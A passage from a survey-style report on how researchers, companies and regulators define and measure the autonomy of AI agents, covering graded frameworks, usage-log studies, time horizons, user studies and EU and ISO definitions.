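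*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent products, traces the new risks of agents to Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three properties, preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and suggests they could be measured from a model's internal representations. Of these, only independent operation clearly appears in the two earlier lists. Researchers have mostly arrived at such properties by reading earlier definitions and reasoning about examples, which may explain why the lists only partly overlap.

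### Four dimensions and their grades

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the most detailed multidimensional account. They compared seven computer-science definitions of "agent" published between 1995 and 2024 and drew four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They concede that not every definition mentions generality.

*Nature* published the framework on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. The new abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, keeps the four dimensions and presents the profiles more confidently, as "guidance for effective AI governance". The definition of an agent also seems to have changed. In the 2025 preprint, agents act "across multiple domains", but the published version requires only one domain, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026). The change removes an inconsistency,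 because DeepMind's AlphaGo, one of the framework's examples, plays only Go. The news report describes the same grade ranges and four example systems as the preprint.

Three of the dimensions have simple grades from 0 to 5. The "principal" in the table is the person or system the agent acts for.

| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
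| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal for critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that require different abilities |
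| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many turnings. They suggest estimating complexity from the number of steps in the plan or the number of objectives the agent has to balance. The top grade combines two very different abilities, interpreting vague goals and creating new ones. An agent that sensibly interprets a traveller's vague request to "get there earlier for less" has done something quite ordinary. Creating its own goals would be far more unusual and more worrying.

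Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. Its grade depends on how much control the agent has over the environment and whether that environment is simulated, mediated, or physical. A simulated environment is self-contained, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles objects directly.

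| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Except for agents that only observe, each step down or to the right in the matrix adds one grade. A step in control therefore counts as much as a step towards the physical world, although nobody has shown that the two are equal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide whose weights may need to change, and mention speed and reversibility as possible additions.

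The columns are a more serious problem for software agents, because none of them fits the rebooking agent. The railway's database is real, so the environment is not simulated. No person stands between the agent and the database, so it is not mediated either, and the agent handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same difficulty with Claude. They place it mainly in a mediated environment but note that it can also act more directly by sending requests to other programs. A fourth column for digital systems would help, but its grades would have to depend on what those systems control, because a request that opens a dam is not comparable to one that reserves a seat.

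They suggest measuring control by "empowerment", or how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On their scale from 0 to 1, control is constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67. Suppose an agent can put a booking into any one of eight states and then read the result. Choosing among eight states takes three yes-or-no decisions, so the agent's influence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the developer sets the maximum at 6 bits, the score is 3/6 = 0.5, which is intermediate, but with a maximum of 12 bits it is 0.25, which is constrained.

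The measure also doesn't account for the stakes, so a choice among eight seats in the same carriage scores the same as a choice among eight non-refundable tickets. A retrieval assistant has some empowerment because it chooses what to read next, even though it changes nothing outside the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect systems that only observe to score close to zero, which would be true of a fixed camera but not of an assistant that writes its own searches.

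Each dimension is meant to inform a different decision about oversight. Autonomy indicates how closely people need to supervise the agent, and efficacy indicates how much harm they need to guard against. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people intended. Generality affects whether rules for a single industry are enough. Complexity and generality need separate grades because a system that manages the world's air traffic would have very complex goals in one domain, while a simple household assistant does easy jobs in many.

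### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the grades into an "agentic profile" and give four examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

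AlphaGo picks its own moves, but people start and end its games, and its actions affect only the board. ChatGPT-3.5 responds only to requests, and people have to check its answers, which can influence their decisions. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions with a browser and other tools. A Waymo car does nothing but drive, but it drives itself among other road users and has to balance safety, speed and comfort.

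Some of the grades are debatable. GC.3 requires a system to split a goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. AlphaGo's A.3 grade assumes that its task includes organising the match. If the task is only to play, AlphaGo needs no help with critical decisions and should be graded higher.

Comparing the four systems in pairs can test whether one scale would be enough. In three of the six pairs (Claude and ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and AlphaGo, Waymo and AlphaGo), one system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension, so any sensible single scale would rank them in the same order. In the other three, each system scores higher on at least one dimension. For example, AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less general, and Waymo is less general than either language model.

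The argument for several dimensions comes largely from comparing language models with cars and game programs. The pair closest to the distinction between assistant and agent is ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools. Claude is one grade higher on three dimensions and the same on generality, and one scale would describe that difference fairly well. But Claude 3.5 is also a newer model from another company, so we can't tell from this pair how much of the difference is due to the tools. Comparing Claude 3.5 with and without its tools would be a better test.

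The rebooking agent shows that language-model systems don't always rank in the same order on every dimension. If it can only change train tickets, its generality is G.1 or G.2, lower than a plain chatbot's. But it is far more autonomous than the chatbot and, unlike the chatbot, can spend the traveller's money.

An agent's profile can also change. New tools can raise efficacy, and memory lets an agent pursue longer-term goals, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. They leave open how much an agent can change before it counts as a different one. 凤凰网 notes that the framework still lacks practical numerical measures and agreement on who should set the boundaries between grades.

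### Minimum requirements and five more dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems without first deciding whether they are agents. Bent grades systems and also decides whether they are agents. To qualify as an agent under Bent's criteria, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Basic chatbots don't qualify because they only turn inputs into outputs.

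Systems that qualify then get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. On environmental interaction, a factory robot that follows set routines ranks near the bottom, a delivery robot that chooses actions to suit its surroundings ranks higher, and a system that invents new combinations of actions for unfamiliar problems ranks higher still. Bent calls the overall result "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

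The main addition is temporal coherence, which Lassiter and Bent describe as logical consistency across memory, context and intent. If a traveller says on Monday that they must arrive by three on Friday, a coherent agent booking the train on Thursday will not choose one that arrives at four on Friday. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no such dimension and treat memory as increasing goal complexity. Bent, in turn, does not grade generality.

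Bent's third requirement is hard to apply to a rebooking agent that deletes its notes after each job. If an "interaction" is one tool call, the agent qualifies because it remembers the sold-out train while it looks for another. If an interaction is a whole conversation, it fails, as it did under the definition in *ASTELD*.

Lassiter and Bent also collected ways to measure each dimension. One, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that has ten opportunities and uses the best tool seven times, misuses a tool twice and ignores a better one once scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45.

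This score measures competence more than agenticness. A retrieval assistant that always picks the right search would score 1, while a clumsy agent with access to the traveller's bank card might score 0.2. A high score in environmental interaction could mean that a system can do many things or that it does a few things well. Anyone building a profile from these tests would need to report how much a system can do separately from how well it does it, much as Feng and colleagues separate agency from capability.

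Adding dimensions doesn't guarantee more information, because some may vary together. *ASTELD* grades platforms on six axes, one of which is autonomy. Its profiles distinguished all eight platforms it compared, but a platform's architecture was closely tied to how it executed tasks. Eight platforms are too few to establish a general pattern, but a larger comparison could show which dimensions researchers can drop.

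### Turning dimensions into a yes-or-no test

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* had to decide which products to list, so grades alone were not enough. Its researchers deliberately did not choose between definitions of "agent" or offer a new one. They drew on Chan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to set four conditions, and a product had to meet all of them:

- *Autonomy.* The product reaches at least Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate grade, A.3.
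- *Goal complexity.* It can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a high-level request.
- *Environmental interaction.* It has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- *Generality.* It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product must also be important enough and practical to study. For example, it must be usable without programming skills, and it must either have attracted enough public interest or come from a sufficiently large or prominent developer. Of the 95 initial candidates, 30 made the list.

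A definition of an agent need not require all four properties. The *Further Details* page on the AI Agent Index website describes agents as systems that show a combination of these properties "to a significant degree", which could also mean that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The choice of rule affects which systems qualify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up their grades, but the totals would be 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for Waymo. A minimum total of 10 would count ChatGPT-3.5 as an agent and exclude AlphaGo, whereas a minimum of A.3 for autonomy would do the opposite.

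The table applies the Index's four conditions to the train systems.

| System | Intermediate autonomy | Three tool calls | Write access and choice of tools | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | No | No | Yes, in conversation |
| Retrieval assistant | Debatable | Yes, if the model chooses the searches | No write access | Only if it covers more than trains |
| Form-filling assistant | Yes, if the click is the only critical decision | Yes, if the model plans the steps | Yes, if the model chooses the tools | Only if it can fill in other forms |
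| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it does more than change tickets |

The chatbot and the retrieval assistant fail. The form-filler can pass even though it never completes a change without a click. The agent, which most people would consider the clearest case of the four, fails if it handles only train tickets. A Waymo car would fail for the same reason, despite having the highest autonomy and efficacy of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples. These exclusions make sense for an index of general-purpose products, which has a separate rule against specialised ones anyway, but they would be strange in a definition of "agent".

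The minimum of three tool calls is the most arbitrary cut-off, and the Index gives no particular reason for choosing three over two or four. If the railway offers a single operation for exchanging tickets, an agent might need only two calls, one to read the booking and one to exchange it. If the developer provides separate tools for searching, checking the fee, cancelling and paying, the same job takes at least five. An agent that writes code can also pack many operations into one call. The minimum excludes systems that look something up once and then answer, but beyond that, the number of calls depends as much on how the developer divided up the tools as on the complexity of the goal.

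The autonomy condition is less arbitrary but harder to apply. A user who approves every payment might fit A.3, where the user makes the critical decisions, or A.2, where the user stays ready to take over. Which one fits depends on how much the agent does between approvals.

Write access has the best justification, because a system that can only read a booking can't change it, however many searches it runs. The Index uses this difference to separate browser agents from the web search in products such as ChatGPT, which mainly retrieves and summarises. But write access is an easier test to pass than the full condition, which requires "substantial changes" to the environment. Saving a page of notes to a file requires write access but is hardly a substantial change.

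### The dispute over ranked levels

Human-factors and military researchers argued about ranked levels for years before anyone built these profiles. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed military work on levels of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* and concluded that it was not much help to designers. The board objected that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator, and that they give the impression that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. It advised the Defense Department to drop the debate over levels and consider how people and machines should share decisions at different stages of a mission. Friday, the assistant in Electric Elves, illustrates the objection about fixed levels because it could change level partway through a single decision.

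*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article by Bradshaw and three colleagues, goes further. Its list of myths includes the ideas that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning autonomous systems. The article distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. The early agent that reserved the wrong library book had more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, because it was free to act but could not manage the job. A single number would hide that mismatch, which its user needed to know about.

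In 2018 Kaber, who had helped create one of the ten-level schemes, questioned assumptions behind such frameworks and called for models that better predict people's behaviour and workload. Endsley, the scheme's co-author, defended levels the same year in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Endsley argued that designers still have to decide which parts of a job the machine will do, and that their decision affects how well operators understand what is happening. Endsley considered the level an important part of a design, alongside others such as when control passes between person and machine.

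Endsley's defence is convincing for design. A developer has to decide whether the rebooking agent waits for a click, and a level names that decision. But the level may not predict how users will perform, which was Kaber's main concern. The automation experiments reviewed earlier found a fairly consistent benefit in routine work but much less consistent effects on people's awareness.

Using levels to decide how strictly to control a system causes more trouble. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Alone, that rule would put tighter controls on the unsupervised calculator than on an agent that can move a company's money after a quick approval. A grade for efficacy would correct this. A single level works better when the decision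 depends on one thing, such as whether a traveller can switch off their phone while the agent works.

### What "level 3" means

People who agree to use levels can still misunderstand each other, because the same number means different things on different scales. The last column shows what level 3 on each scale would mean for a system that changes train tickets.

| Scale | Range | Meaning of level 3 | Train example |
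|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | The machine lists options and suggests one | Recommends the 15:10 |
| Endsley and Kaber | 1–10 | The person decides and the computer carries it out | Makes the change the traveller has specified |
| SAE International's J3016 | 0–5 | The system drives and a person stays ready to take over | Rebooks alone, but the traveller must be reachable |
| Hugging Face's stars | 0–3 | The model starts another agentic workflow, or writes and runs code | Starts a second agent to study the refund rules |
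| Mirsky | 0–5 | The system hands control back when it reaches its limits | Rebooks unless it recognises that it can't interpret the fare rules |
| Data agents | 0–5 | The agent designs the workflow under supervision | Plans the whole change while the traveller supervises |
| Morris and colleagues | 0–5 | The AI is a collaborator | Works out with the traveller what to change |
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | The agent leads and consults the user | Asks whether time or money matters more, then continues |
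| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 0–5 | The agent does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Compares the trains and asks the traveller to settle the choice |
| Shao and colleagues | 1–5, with 1 the most automated | Person and agent are equal partners | Shares the work with the traveller |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a level 3 system can't make the booking itself, but on J3016's it can complete the booking while the traveller does something else. This confusion already affects descriptions of real products. *ASTELD* places OpenClaw's design as high as L4 on a five-level scale from Interface EU, while Shapira and colleagues placed their OpenClaw agents at L2 on Mirsky's. Both grades may be right, since the first describes what the software allows and the second describes how particular agents behaved. A reader who saw only the numbers would probably assume that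 the researchers disagreed.

The 2025 Index equates Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 with Feng and colleagues' L2, but the two don't match well. At A.3, the agent does most of the work and needs its principal only for critical decisions. At L2, the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time. That sounds more like A.2. A user who only gives preferences or approves important actions is at L3 or L4.

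The Index's researchers have some grounds for their choice. L2 is the lowest level at which Feng and colleagues' agent can work on its own part of a job while the user does something else, and Kevin Feng, who led the work on that scale, also co-wrote the Index. But an agent can work independently on some tasks without doing most of them. For example, a traveller might choose the train, fill in the form and pay, while the agent drafts a plan and looks up the fees. This division of work is normal at L2 but falls short of A.3.

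The mismatch could determine whether the Index lists a product that never goes beyond L2. It makes no difference for a product that can also run at L3 or above, as many can with the right settings. The researchers could avoid the problem by using one scale to set the minimum and the other only for description.

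## Measuring autonomy in systems people use

A grade for a product's design doesn't show how much autonomy people give the product. A coding agent may ask for approval before every command by default, but its users can turn that setting off. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have analysed usage logs, compared products' public documents and watched people try agents for the first time.

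### Anthropic's usage study

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions, used two sources of data. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link separate calls into sessions. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could follow each session from start to finish.

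| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% at about 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
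| Tool calls that appear to have a human involved | Public API | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | Public API | 0.8% |

The rise in the 99.9th percentile of turn length reflects a small number of ambitious uses, since only one turn in a thousand is longer than that. Most turns stayed short throughout the period.

Experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, because interrupting is an alternative to approving each action. A traveller who checks every step can refuse when the agent proposes the wrong date, while one who lets the agent run has to stop it after noticing the mistake. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions one by one to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

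That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so new users start out approving actions whether or not they prefer to. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing from the start to let the agent act without approval.

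Interruptions are also weak evidence that users are paying attention. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and no one can tell from a log whether they were watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some of those may reflect impatience more than oversight.

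Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who is offered a choice is a consultant (L3) and one who is asked for approval is an approver (L4), so one product can put a user in both roles in a single session. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

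### What the tool-call figures leave out

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is only partly reassuring. If an agent makes 125 tool calls to plan and book a trip, and only the payment can't be undone, then 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every trip it books includes an irreversible purchase. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 0.8% is also about 8,000 actions.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement appeared to fall as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. On the other hand, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

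Claude also scored the sampled calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This supports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's decision to grade autonomy separately from the effects an agent can have. Restaurant reservations, the closest case to the train booking, scored 3 to 4 for autonomy.

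The study covers one provider's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs that take many calls, such as repeatedly editing files. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check Claude's classifications.

Turn length is also a weak proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes sooner without being less autonomous, and an agent that divides its work among several helpers may take shorter turns.

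### Later data

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code use at client companies in spring 2026, reports a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineering work, and its customers differ from Anthropic's wider user base, so the figure doesn't show that the longest turns have doubled since January. The median was one minute, which is also the shortest length the study's formula can produce.

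Some of the longest runs involved a lot of waiting. In a small sample, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting on an automated build and test process, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing any output. An agent that checks a railway's website all afternoon for a cheaper seat would also have a long turn, though it might make only one decision.

Jellyfish Research also reports that in 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. The difference is partly due to turn length, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one.

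The two studies differ on whether new models lengthen turns. Anthropic found that turns lengthened smoothly across model releases and inferred that factors besides capability, such as growing trust, were involved. Jellyfish Research saw the longest turns exceed 150 minutes when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, and credits the new model. But the longest turns later settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100, so the jump may reflect people trying out a new model as much as a lasting change.

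A better measure might be who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In Castelfranchi's terms, people mostly gave Claude autonomy over means.

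The split also affected how much Claude did between messages. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, compared with about 8 when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. It also took more actions per prompt for users who showed more expertise in the task, with about 12 in expert sessions and 5 in novice ones. Users who delegate more therefore don't necessarily understand the task less, although the expertise ratings also came from Claude.

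The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. The excluded use probably includes many of the most autonomous runs, such as those a program starts on a schedule.

### Why a time horizon does not measure autonomy

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes an estimate of the longest tasks that models can complete, called a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way.

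METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. The curve can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

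The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and METR's tests involve no user who could approve or correct the agent's work. Changing a train ticket might take a person ten minutes, so it would count as a short task even if an agent did it alone, while a programming job that takes an expert five hours would count as long even if the user approved every command.

The horizon doesn't measure the agent's running time either. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Jellyfish Research confuses the horizon with running time when it uses METR's trend to predict how many hours agents will be able to run on a single task.

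Anthropic compared its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours. It warned that the two figures are not directly comparable but still concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison does little to support that conclusion, because the horizon is measured by how long tasks take human experts, and an agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

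Anthropic's internal data show that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, but the data don't show how much further this trend could go.

The current horizon is hard to state precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If the horizon has doubled every four to seven months since Opus 4.6 came out in February, the best models would be at roughly 30 to 70 hours in December, though this extrapolation starts from an uncertain estimate.

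The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, the models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. A long time horizon on automatically scored tasks may therefore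 be little help in judging whether an agent should decide which task is worth doing.

METR (2026) also points out that estimating how much a model speeds up someone's work would require data on the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking. Those data would have to come from sources such as editor logs or screen recordings, which would also help in studying autonomy in use.

### How the Index rated 30 products

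Usage logs cover only the products of companies that share them. The researchers behind *The 2025 AI Agent Index* compared 30 products from different companies using Feng and colleagues' levels. These are the usual ranges for each type:

| Type | Products | Autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | The agent usually does one set of actions, then waits for the user |
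| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | The user has little chance to intervene during a task |
| Enterprise agents, at design time | 13 | L1–L2 | A person sets the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI help |
| Enterprise agents, once deployed | The same 13 | L3–L5 | An event such as a new email can start a run without anyone present |

The enterprise agents have two ratings because a person is closely involved in building them but may be absent when they run. If a railway's staff set up an agent to answer refund requests, the agent would be at L1 or L2 during setup and perhaps at L5 once it ran without them.

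Products of the same type also differ in autonomy. The researchers rated ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4, partly because it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. They rated Perplexity's Comet browser L4 to L5 because once a task has started, it continues without asking for such approval. When an agent buys a train ticket, this difference could determine whether the traveller sees the price before paying. Even within one chat product, an ordinary reply may be L1 and a deep research run L3 to L5.

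HubSpot's Breeze agents reach L5 when an event triggers them automatically, but the researchers found no documented way to stop them. Feng and colleagues expect the developer of an L5 agent to provide an emergency off-switch. Breeze may have an undocumented one, but a buyer who relies on the L5 label might assume it has an off-switch, which nobody has confirmed.

The ratings describe products as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public documents and, when they could, explored interfaces through demos and accounts. They did not test how the agents behaved. They invited every company to correct its entry. According to the AI Agent Index website, 23% of the companies responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

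Some products have changed since then. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists goal, loop, background and scheduled modes for Claude Code, and a goal mode and automations for OpenAI's Codex. Both products are in the Index, which groups Claude Code with the chat applications. That group's usual range of L1 to L3 no longer fits Claude Code's scheduled runs, which would be close to L4 if the agent waits for approval before taking important actions, and closer to L5 if it does not.

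### What users expect an agent to do

Someone may use an L4 product without knowing that it is one. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, which Lassiter and Bent cited on misunderstandings about taking over, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people using two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. Each had 20 minutes for each of two tasks and thought aloud while working. Possible tasks included planning a three-day holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

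Many users didn't know how much an agent would do with a request. Some typed only the first step, planning to give the next one later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long, detailed prompts because they thought everything depended on getting the first message right. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". A badly worded question to a chatbot may take one more message to fix, but an agent may have taken several actions before the user notices the misunderstanding.

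People also misunderstood their own role. Operator asked some participants to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides, and one thought they were supposed to make the slides. In other cases the agent asked too little, and one participant planning a holiday complained that it had not asked how many beds or which view they wanted. Many wanted to choose flights themselves because their preferences about stops, times and frequent-flyer miles were hard to put into words. Similarly, a traveller who asks for an "earlier, cheaper" train may not think to rule out one that leaves at six in the morning until the agent picks it.

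Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing." Participants still rated the products highly for usability, perhaps partly because the experience was new.

The study had no chatbot group, so it can't show that these problems are worse with agents than with chatbots. The participants were novices, and the researchers chose tasks they knew were feasible. OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT Agent, so some of the specific faults may be gone. But the study is direct evidence that a user can have a takeover button without understanding when or why to use it.

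### Combining logs, documents and user studies

The frozen Operator sessions show why researchers need more than one kind of evidence. A log might record such a session as a long, uninterrupted turn, which looks like high autonomy. The product's documents would correctly state that the user could take over. Researchers would have to watch the session or ask the user about it to learn that the agent was stuck and the user was waiting for it to finish.

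For an agent that changes train tickets, each source could answer a different question about approval before payment:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the developer says the agent asks before paying | Whether it does so, and whether users turn the question off |
| Logs | How often it asks, and how often users refuse or interrupt | Whether users read the question |
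| User studies | Whether travellers understand what they are approving | How common a misunderstanding is among all customers |

Logs are the best source for rates and trends if they cover unattended runs as well as interactive ones. Documents allow comparisons between companies that keep their logs private. A user study can reveal why an approval rate is high. A rate of 99% could mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody reads its requests. A developer could plant known errors to find out which is true, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest.

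## How laws and standards draw the line

Most AI laws and standards define AI broadly, then set stricter requirements depending on what a system is used for, what it can change or how closely people supervise it. They do not use a single test to separate agents from assistants.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies the same definition of an AI system to a chatbot and to an agent that spends money. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

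The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 set this minimum very low. They exclude systems designed to work only under full manual control, but a system that needs a person to type in the input still meets the minimum if it produces the output by itself, as a plain chatbot does. The requirement to infer excludes more software, generally including scripts that only follow rules written by people, even if they run unattended.

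Many of the Act's duties depend on a system's purpose, so it treats some assistants as strictly as agents. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not changing train tickets. Under Article 6, a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only does something limited, such as preparing material for a person's assessment. A program that converts job applications to a common format might qualify for this exemption. One that ranks the applicants would not, even if a recruiter makes every decision, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

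Under the EU AI Act, autonomy matters more once a system counts as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The Act also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can access among the factors for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that do have extra duties.

### ISO, Singapore and the United States

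ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines "agent" much more broadly than "autonomous". An AI agent is an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve its goals. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard ranks autonomy above "full automation", in which a system performs its whole mission without help. Luck and colleagues similarly reserved "autonomous" for agents that generate their own goals.

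The standard dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and ISO's committee later drafted an amendment on generative AI. The standard only defines terms and imposes no duties, but a contract or regulation that used its definition of "autonomous" would fail to cover nearly every product that companies now sell as an autonomous agent.

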